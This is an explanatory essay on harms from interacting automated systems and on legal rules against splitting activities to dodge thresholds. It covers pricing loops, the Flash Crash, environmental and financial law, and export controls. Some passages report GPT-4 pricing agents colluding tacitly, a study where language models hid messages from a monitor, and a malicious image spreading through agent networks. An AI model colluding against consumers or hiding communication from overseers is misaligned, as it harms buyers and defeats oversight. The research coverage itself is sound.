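An assembly can do harm that none of its components would do alone, even if it is not very capable and has no goal of its own. In April 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, to more than $23 million, while used copies cost as little as $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how he worked out the cause by checking the two sellers' prices daily.

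### Two sellers and a textbook

The sellers called themselves profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, presumably to stay slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. It would therefore have needed a large margin, and it could hope that its many good ratings would attract buyers despite its higher price.

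Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23.7 million after ln(237,000) / ln(1.268) cycles, or about 52. With one cycle a day, that takes a little over seven weeks. The starting price of $100 is a reasonable guess. When somebody finally noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

Against a competitor who kept the price at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and both prices would have stayed there. A regulator who tested either program this way would have found nothing wrong. The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Two copies of profnath's program would have cut the price by about 0.3% per cycle, halving it in about 200 days. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase,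 but neither had one.

Nobody seems to have bought the book at these prices, so the episode was harmless. A similar loop among the hospitals in the earlier example would leave patients without a drug.

### The Flash Crash

More sophisticated programs disrupted American financial markets on 6 May 2010. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the afternoon in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

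Share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

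Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold a large position for long. They soon wanted to sell too.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-Mini falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
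| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund company had made a sale of this size before, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time, the same number took about 20 minutes, because the program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the program's own selling raised the volume, which made it sell even faster.

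A simplified calculation shows when this feedback grows instead of fading. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, including the first sale. In the next minute, the program sells another 0.09k contracts in response. If k is 5, each contract sold leads to only 0.45 further sales, and the effect fades. If k is more than about 11, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. In the worst 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so k could have been high for short periods.

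The crisis then spread to individual shares. As a safety measure, many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far. The programs stopped at about the same time, and many firms stayed out of the market while they checked whether their data was wrong or a catastrophe had happened. Some orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post because the rules require them always to quote something. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

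Each firm's pause was prudent by itself, but together the pauses removed the buyers. The exchange halted all E-Mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Economists and regulators have argued about how much high-frequency traders were to blame for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. In a 2014 version, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tended to take the last few contracts at the best available price before slower traders could, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving. The official account of what triggered the crash drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two are not independent. In a survey of financial advisers the month after the crash, over 80% named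 "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main contributor. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". That seems right, because the crash needed a large careless order, a market with few buyers and programs that reacted to each other within seconds.

Regulators responded with more pauses. Under a trial rule, trading in a share stopped for five minutes across all American markets if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. The rule covered S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and a wider group from September. The SEC was also considering a limit that would block trades outside a price band but let others continue. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening, and think taxes or fees on fast trading would mostly hurt slower investors.

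The lasting damage was small. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, but the main indices soon recovered most of it. Kirilenko and colleagues doubt that such events do much harm to how markets allocate resources. Financial markets are unusual, however, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once and cancel the worst trades that evening. If a failure left a hospital's patients without medicine for a week, no one could undo the missed treatment afterwards.

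### High prices without an agreement

Programs can also harm outsiders while working as their owners would like. Two competing firms collude when they agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without communicating, because each has learned that the other will respond to a price cut with one of its own.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs that only set prices for competing firms can learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which means they tried different actions and kept a running estimate of the long-term reward from each one in each situation. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs reached prices above the competitive level and learned to punish price cuts by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods.

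The incentives are easy to calculate from the demand formula in these experiments. The table shows two firms' profits in one period, assuming each item costs $1 to make and there are 100 potential customers.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither firm can gain by changing its price alone from there. The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge $1.92. From that price, firm A can gain $7 for one period by undercutting to $1.65. But if firm B responds by cutting its price to $1.47 and A has to match it, both make $22, which is $12 less than at $1.92, so a single period of punishment costs A more than it gained by undercutting.

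Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. Nobody told them to collude or that their competitor was a computer, and they could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Agents told repeatedly that profit was important charged more than agents told that lower prices usually increase sales, and earned combined profits close to a monopolist's.

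To find out why, the researchers returned to early points in the experiment and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans used the term. Language models can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and tended to specialise in different products instead of competing.

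The usual objection is that laboratory conditions make collusion too easy. Q-learning programs need a long training period, during which a real firm would lose money, and competitors can easily exploit them. A laboratory market may also have only two sellers, who see each other's prices immediately and never face a new competitor. Fish and colleagues answer part of this objection by using language models, which need no extra training. Their results also held up when they added random changes, gave the firms different levels of demand or different pricing agents, or used the newer GPT-5.2. But their main experiment still had two sellers, and each agent could see every price from the last 100 periods. Language models are also general systems, so these experiments are weaker evidence about narrow systems than the Q-learning experiments are.

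The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, who found that adopting these programs raised profit margins by 9% in markets with more than one seller, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. A program could raise margins without collusion, for example by predicting demand better, but the larger increase with two sellers fits collusion because one competitor is easier to watch and punish than several. The petrol market is also fairly similar to the laboratory conditions, since a few local sellers display their prices for nearly identical products. It is much less clear that the manufacturer's pricing service could learn to collude over custom brackets, whose prices its competitors may never see.

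### When one failure leads to another

The textbook's price and the fund company's selling both grew because each change produced a larger one. The same condition determines whether an epidemic spreads, and it applies to failures in a network of AI systems. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is less than 1, the expected total is

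1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is greater than 1, the sum has no limit, and the failures can spread until few working components are left.

Suppose that in a large network, each service passes its results to four others, and a bad result has a 20% chance of making each recipient fail. R is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a single failure leads to an average of five failures in total, counting the first. If each service starts passing its results to six others, R rises to 1.2. A small disturbance can now spread through much of the network, although no service has become less reliable. About 63% of single failures would still die out by chance, so an operator could see several small failures die out and wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

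R can also change quickly. In the year before the Flash Crash, the market had absorbed two sales of E-Minis at least as large as the fund company's. On 6 May, the market had already lost more than half its buying interest when the order arrived.

The two booksellers' programs formed a feedback loop, in which the same few components keep affecting each other. A failure can also spread to new components, which is called contagion. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one malicious image spread through a simulated network of up to a million AI agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps.

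Ordinary mistakes can similarly accumulate as information passes between systems. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well it could answer factual questions about the original. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each step lost only about 6% of the remaining accuracy, which a reader of any single rewrite could easily miss. Both experiments used language models, but a narrow translation service could also garble facts.

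Components can also fail together without affecting each other, because they depend on the same thing. Suppose the manufacturer's design service makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of brackets, and its inspection service misses 10% of dangerous brackets. If the errors are independent, 0.2% of brackets are dangerous and pass inspection. But if a developer adapted both services from one general model, the inspection service may be more likely to miss the mistakes the design service makes. In the worst case, it misses all of them, and the figure rises to 2%. R would not capture this risk, because neither failure causes the other.

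Hammond and colleagues expect many systems to have dependencies in common, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models and those companies use much of the same training data. A two-property rule might not help, because companies could comply by distilling a thousand narrow services from one general model. Those services could inherit the same flaws even though they would count as separate systems.

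### Classifying the risks

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI systems into three kinds: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people need them to compete. They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
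|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Systems deceive each other or bargain badly because each has private information |
| Network effects | A small change in the components or their connections alters the whole network |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Systems cannot make credible promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw |
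| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between systems give attackers new opportunities |

Only emergent agency requires the group to gain something like generality or a goal of its own. The Flash Crash is the standard example of destabilising dynamics, although the simultaneous pauses also fit under network effects. Hammond and colleagues accept that the factors overlap. The textbook loop is harder to classify because the booksellers were competitors, but neither gained anything by pricing a book at millions of dollars. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote, noting that the critical feature is sometimes the systems' incompetence and not their objectives.

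They acknowledge that most research on unstable interactions has used simple programs in small, abstract games, and they know of no chaotic behaviour in today's most advanced AI systems. They still suggest precautions, such as automatic pauses, limits on how many systems can interact, greater variety in the underlying models, and gradual updates so that a faulty new version doesn't reach every component at once.

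Reading the messages systems send each other may not be enough to detect collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Motwani and colleagues asked one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got its messages through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Hiding messages would probably be harder for a narrow system that couldn't write free text.

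Like the hospitals' purchasing services, the booksellers' programs would score low under a two-property rule. Each was autonomous but neither general nor expert, and ten thousand of them together would still have only one of the three properties. To find out whether a disturbance would grow, a tester would have to introduce a small fault into the connected system, or a realistic copy of it, and count how many other components failed as a result. The tester would have to repeat this with the system under strain, since a market that can absorb a large sale in calm conditions may not be able to in turbulent ones.

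## Rules against splitting in environmental and financial law

A threshold gives people a reason to divide what it measures into parts that fall below it. If banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, a customer with $50,000 can make six smaller deposits. If only projects with significant effects need a full environmental study, a company can propose one long pipeline as several short ones. A two-property rule has a similar threshold between two properties and three.

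Legislators and judges have responded to this problem with anti-segmentation rules, which treat nominally separate activities as one so that people can't avoid a duty by splitting an activity into parts. Each rule needs a test for which parts belong together, and these tests differ a great deal.

### Logging roads and pipelines

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out or permit. Projects with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. For other projects, a shorter environmental assessment that finds no significant impact is often enough. An agency could therefore avoid the full statement by assessing a large project in pieces that each looked insignificant.

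In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the president, issued regulations against splitting actions into parts. Agencies had to consider "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one triggered another, if one could not proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

According to Hapke (1985), an appeal court first interpreted this regulation in *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case about a logging road in Idaho. The Forest Service had assessed only the road and found no significant impact. It then wrote separate assessments for two timber sales that would use the road, without considering the combined effects, according to AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson*. The court ordered a single statement for the road and the sales. The Forest Service objected that future sales were too speculative to analyse, but the court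 replied that they were definite enough to justify building the road, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Peterson*. An agency that uses later activities to justify a project can't easily claim to know too little about them to study them.

The result depends heavily on the facts. In a 1986 ruling about another forest road (reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), a court found that the roadworks and nearby timber sales were not connected. Loggers had worked in the area since 1968, the agency had already prepared a full statement for the surrounding forest, and having no road was no longer an option.

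The best illustration of the test is *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, Brown and Silberman, 2014), a pipeline case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid a wider pipe alongside an old one that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission to do the work as four projects. The first covered about 130 miles, and the others filled the gaps with 6.8, 40 and 7.9 miles. FERC assessed the 40-mile project without considering the other three. Environmental groups said this project cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four together permanently cleared 628.

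The court asked whether each project had logical end points and "substantial independent utility", meaning it would be useful without the others. FERC argued that one end point was no more logical than another. The judges answered that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC also pointed out that the company had signed up separate customers for each project's extra capacity. But all the gas flowed through all the sections, and no customer took gas from the 40-mile project alone.

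The projects also depended on each other financially. The first added capacity for 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day with 130 miles of pipe. The third added 636,000 with only 40 miles, almost six times as much per mile, because the earlier work had made further expansion cheap. The company said it hadn't known at the start that it would upgrade the entire line. The judges accepted that this might be true but ruled against FERC because the connections were obvious by the time FERC reviewed the third project. Opponents did not have to prove that anyone had planned to split the work.

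Edwards and colleagues distinguished the pipeline case from an earlier one about widening 16 miles of highway near Washington. Every road in a network makes the others more useful, so if mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no road could count as separate. The pipeline had a single entrance and exit, with no branches. The test therefore works much better for a chain than for a network whose parts also serve many other purposes.

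Its other weakness is that it depends on timing. The judges wrote that the case for treating the projects separately would have been stronger if the first had entered service ten years before the third. JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything* reports that a later court called it "critical" that all four projects had been under construction or under review at the same time. A company willing to wait could therefore build the same pipeline in stages without a combined study.

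### What remains of the NEPA rule

The regulations behind these decisions no longer exist. President Trump revoked the order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to issue them, and CEQ withdrew them effective April 2025. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. CEQ concluded that without the order, it had no authority to bind other agencies. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so the rule against splitting can vary between agencies.

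Case law also supports the rule. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative effect on a region. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) still cites that decision as authority against segmentation. It also cites highway rules that require logical end points and independent utility, although the Department of Transportation issued a revision of those rules the following month.

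In May 2025 the Supreme Court made splitting much harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had not studied in detail the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Court ruled 8–0 that the board didn't have to. An agency need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its authority, and judges must defer substantially to its decision about where one project ends and another begins.

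Kranz and Perls warn that the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling could blur the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation. The Court did leave some room for combining projects. According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County*, the Court accepted that some projects may be interrelated and close in time and place, such as a ski resort and homes built next door at the same time.

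Lower courts have mostly sided with agencies since then. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit let FERC review 1,000 feet of pipeline at the Mexican border separately from the 155-mile pipeline it would connect to (Mallen, Das and colleagues, 2025, *DC Circuit Embraces Seven County in FERC Pipeline Review Proceeding*). The following month, the same court held that FERC need not study a pipeline and the new power plant turbine it would supply with gas as connected actions, because FERC has no authority over power plants (*Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2025). One of the judges, Cornelia Pillard, did not join that part of the opinion (National Law Review). The court added that any error would have been harmless, because the challengers had not identified anything more that a combined study would reveal (Climate Litigation Database).

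Those cases involved a second project that FERC did not regulate or chose not to regulate. The Fifth Circuit went further in a case that resembles the Tennessee Gas dispute. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court let FERC leave new compressors out of its review of a pipeline expansion, even though FERC itself had approved the compressors earlier. The court accepted this as a "manageable line".

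Challengers could probably still win a case with facts like those in *Thomas* or *Delaware Riverkeeper*. In both, one agency had authority over all the parts, and the parts overlapped in time or depended on each other for their justification. But an agency now has to show only that separating the parts was reasonable, and it has an easy defence if a different agency regulates one of them.

### Salami slicing in Europe

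The European Union's environmental assessment directive also requires a study of projects likely to have significant effects. For many kinds of project, member states can set thresholds below which no study is necessary. Ireland set its threshold at 50 hectares for peat extraction and 70 hectares for planting new forests. Ten neighbours could each have dug up 45 hectares of bog, 450 hectares in total, without any study.

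In case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these thresholds broke the directive. A country exceeds its discretion if it considers only the size of each project and ignores its nature, its location and the cumulative effect of several projects. The Court said that a state must prevent anyone from defeating the directive's purpose by splitting projects. It did not require proof that any particular developer had tried to. Many small operations were destroying the peat bogs, and the damage was the same whether or not the operators had coordinated.

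Case C-142/07, *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (2008), was a more typical example of salami slicing, or dividing a project into small pieces. The city of Madrid was rebuilding its inner ring road as a series of separate works, and an environmental group argued that the city should have assessed them together. The Court repeated that splitting a project could not circumvent the directive. It told the Spanish court to check whether the works had to be assessed together because of their proximity, similarities and interactions.

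This test considers effects more directly than the American one, so it can include projects with different owners. But proximity, similarity and interaction are matters of degree, and two national courts could reasonably disagree about the same road. Cumulation can also be hard on the last applicant. If nine landowners have already drained most of a bog, the tenth may face a costly study for adding slightly to damage the others caused.

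### When several polluters are one source

The US Clean Air Act uses a much more mechanical test. A "major" source of air pollution needs an operating permit, and the usual threshold is 100 tons of a pollutant a year. An owner could try to stay below that by calling each chimney a separate source. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore adds up the emissions of facilities that meet all three of these conditions:

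- The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- They belong to the same major industrial group in a standard government classification.

In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeal court, had to decide what "adjacent" means. Summit owned a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur compounds from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied it, spread over 43 square miles. The plant emitted just under 100 tons a year, so counting even a few of the wells with it would have made it a major source. EPA argued that the wells and plant were adjacent because they worked together as one operation. The court held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, and that no functional relationship can make distant places adjacent.

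A company can apply this test in advance with a map, a list of owners and an industry code, but the test misses even completely interdependent operations if they are far apart or have different owners. If Summit had sold the wells to an independent company, they would have failed the control condition too, although the same gas would have flowed through the same pipes. Since 2018, EPA has narrowed that condition by asking whether one company can dictate decisions that affect the other's compliance with air pollution rules. A large customer's ordinary economic influence over its supplier is not enough.

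### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. A bank must add transactions together if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. If three friends each deposit $4,000 in cash for the same customer on the same day, the bank must report the $12,000 total as long as it knows the deposits are for that customer.

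This rule applies to one bank and one day at a time, so a customer could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or by using two banks that don't share information. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to structure transactions to evade the report. Prosecutors can add up deposits across banks and weeks, but they have to prove that the customer was trying to evade it.

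In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much the government has to prove to convict someone of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed $160,000 to a casino in Reno, Nevada, and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When an official told him that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay with instead. He clearly meant to avoid the reports, but the law at the time punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the Court ruled 5–4 that the government also had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal.

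Later the same year, Congress removed the requirement that prosecutors show a person knew that evading the reporting duty was a crime. They must still show that the person knew about the duty and meant to evade it.

Intent is difficult to infer from a pattern of deposits. A restaurant that deposits $8,000 a day may simply be taking in $8,000 a day. The tax authorities seized money from several small businesses with similar patterns, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

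### Steps in a tax plan

Tax law has many thresholds and exemptions that depend on the form of a transaction, which lets people choose a series of small steps with a lower tax than the direct route. Under the step-transaction doctrine, American courts can ignore the intermediate steps and tax the whole series as one transaction. They have developed three tests for when to do so:

- The binding-commitment test joins the steps if, when the first took place, somebody was legally bound to take the later ones.
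- The end-result test joins them if the parties intended from the outset to use them to reach a particular result.
- The mutual-interdependence test joins them if the first would have been pointless without the rest.

The Supreme Court looked for a binding commitment in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company had transferred about 57% of a subsidiary to its shareholders in 1961 and the other 43% in 1963. Shareholders would have owed less tax if the two transfers had counted as one. The Court refused to combine them because the company had made no binding promise in 1961 to complete the second. Here the taxpayers wanted to join the steps and the government wanted to separate them, a possibility that can be easy to overlook when the usual worry is evasion.

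The Tax Court applied all three tests in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). The owners of several McDonald's restaurants in Florida exchanged them for shares in McDonald's. The exchange could be free of immediate tax if the owners kept a stake in the combined business, but they sold nearly all the shares within a year. The government argued that the exchange and the later sale were a single sale for cash. The court found that the owners had not been bound to sell the shares, had not intended to sell them when they made the exchange, and would have had reason to make the exchange even without the later sale. It therefore treated the steps as separate. Under Treasury regulations issued since then, most later sales of this kind no longer affect whether the exchange is immediately taxed.

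A planner can avoid the binding-commitment test by never signing a contract for the second step. The end-result test is harder to avoid, but it depends on evidence of intentions that people may not have written down. The interdependence test is based on the transactions themselves, so it requires less evidence of intent, but a lawyer can often supply an independent reason for each step. Courts have not settled when each test applies, and the choice of test can decide a case.

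### Shareholders who act as a group

Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must disclose the holding, so that the company and other investors are warned of a possible takeover attempt. Four investment funds with 4.9% each would together own 19.6% without any crossing the threshold. The law therefore treats investors who act together "for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of" shares as one person and counts their shares together.

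In *GAF Corp. v. Milstein* (1971), members of one family together owned slightly more than 10% of a class of GAF's shares, then the threshold for disclosure. GAF alleged that they had agreed to seek control of the company. The family replied that they had bought no shares since the law took effect. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that forming the group could be enough to trigger the duty to disclose, even if no member bought another share. An agreement alone can therefore take a group over a threshold, even if nothing else about its parts has changed.

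Members of a group don't have to sign anything, and courts can infer an agreement from the circumstances. But shareholders who independently reach the same conclusion are not a group. In what lawyers call a "wolf pack", hedge funds buy shares in the same company within days of each other because each expects the others to support a campaign against the company's managers. The funds can put as much pressure on the company as a formal alliance could, but each remains below the threshold unless somebody can show that they acted together.

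Proving that investors talked to each other may not be enough to show that they formed a group. In *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* (2011), a trial judge found that two hedge funds formed a group while preparing to challenge a railway company's board. The Second Circuit sent the case back because the judge had not specifically found that they combined for the purpose of acquiring the company's shares.

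### Control, function, timing, purpose and effect

Several of these rules require intent, but of different kinds. The structuring offence requires a purpose of evading the report. A shareholder group needs only a common purpose concerning the shares, and it must disclose its holdings even if no member thought about the 5% threshold. The end-result test requires a plan to reach the result, whether or not the plan had anything to do with tax.

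Only the two environmental assessment rules can readily be applied to the combined activities of people who never coordinated, because a public authority, which receives everyone's applications and can compare them, has the duty to consider the whole. Where the duty falls on the parties themselves, as it does on shareholders, the law generally requires some link between them, since a person can't disclose or add up what strangers are doing. The American environmental rule is now much weaker on uncoordinated activities, because an agency can usually leave out projects it doesn't regulate.

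| Rule | What the test looks at | Must someone prove intent? | Can it reach parties who never coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA segmentation | Function and timing, within the agency's authority | No | Yes, but rarely since *Seven County* |
| EU rule on splitting projects | Effect, together with proximity, similarity and interaction | No | Yes |
| Clean Air Act single source | Control, location and industry | No | No |
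| Adding up cash transactions | Whose money it is, and timing | No, but the bank must know of the link | No |
| Structuring offence | Purpose | Yes, a purpose of evading the report | No |
| Step transaction: binding commitment | Legal obligation at the time of the first step | No, a contract is enough | No |
| Step transaction: end result | Purpose | Yes, a plan to reach the result | No |
| Step transaction: mutual interdependence | Function | No | Rarely |
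| Shareholder group under section 13(d) | Joint action and its purpose | Yes, a common purpose, but not one of evasion | No |

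## Aggregation in export controls and AI law

The rules against splitting mostly add up amounts of one thing, such as cash, shares or tons of pollution. Some American export controls also account for what parts could do together. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that restricts exports of goods with both civil and military uses, has had to decide when weak processors together amount to one powerful computer. A similar problem arises with AI models, but so far AI laws mostly assess each model separately.

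### Boards that add up to a computer

An exporter who needs a licence for a powerful computer might instead ship processor boards, each well below the performance limit, for the customer to connect. Entry 4A003 on the Commerce Control List, the bureau's catalogue of restricted goods, therefore covers both finished computers and electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to improve "performance by aggregation of processors". The assemblies are covered if their combined performance would exceed the limit.

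US export controls measure computers by adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced. An exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed at 64-bit calculations by a weight, then adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The total is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second after weighting. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70, partly because large commercial servers were getting close to the old one.

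Suppose a board of vector processors performs 12 trillion calculations per second, which counts as 10.8 weighted teraflops. Six boards total 64.8, which is under the limit in entry 4A003, and seven total 75.6, which is over it. The entry covers even a single board exported on its own if the maker designed it for a computer that can hold seven or more, but not if the largest computer it fits holds six.

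This test depends on the maker's design, so it works before anyone has built the powerful computer. It would be harder to apply to AI services, because the maker of a delivery service may publish a standard interface without knowing what customers will connect to it. The formula's technical notes also exclude processors that communicate only through an ordinary network or through software, as the manufacturer's twelve services would. Processors' performance can sensibly be added up because they all do arithmetic, but bargaining and bracket design have no common unit.

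### Small orders and small shares

Exporters can send low-value orders of some controlled goods to many countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets a different value limit for each category of goods. If the limit is $5,000, an exporter may not present a $9,000 order as two orders of $4,500. Exporters and customers also may not "structure or adjust" orders to fit under the limit.

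One recipient also can't receive more than twelve times the limit in a year, or $60,000 here. This cap applies even without any intent to evade, and it counts shipments that reach the same final recipient through different middlemen. But both limits apply to each category separately, so a customer could order $4,000 worth of goods in each of two categories with a $5,000 limit, even if it needed both to build one machine. Counting this way would therefore miss an assembly whose parts all do different jobs.

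Another rule does add up different parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content* uses "de minimis", a legal term for an amount too small to matter, for American parts in foreign products. Under the Bureau's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, a firm calculates the share by adding up the market value of the American parts that would need a licence for the destination and dividing the total by the value of the product. American controls usually don't apply if the share is 25% or less, or 10% or less for a few countries under the tightest restrictions.

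Suppose a foreign firm sells a machine for $100,000 with three such parts, worth $9,000, $8,000 and $6,000. No part exceeds 10% of the price, but together they make up 23%. American controls would apply to sales of the machine to the most restricted countries, but not to sales elsewhere. A fourth part worth $3,000 would raise the share to 26%, and the controls would then apply to sales to the other countries too.

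However, a part's price is a poor guide to what it contributes. If the firm added $20,000 worth of foreign equipment and raised its price by the same amount, the American share would fall from 26% to 21.7%, although the American parts would do the same work. For some products, the bureau therefore applies its controls however small the American share is. One example is a foreign computer above the 4A003 limit that contains certain controlled American chips and is bound for one of a specified group of countries. An AI rule that ignored cheap components would need a similar exception, because a small controller may cost little and still make the assembly work.

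### Chips designed to miss a threshold

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, citing weapons development and surveillance. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the rule covered chips that could both perform at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because AI developers train large models on many chips at once, and slow connections limit what the chips can do together.

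Nvidia responded by slowing the connections. Within weeks it was selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanges 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, it later cut the bandwidth of its more powerful H100 by about half to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used.

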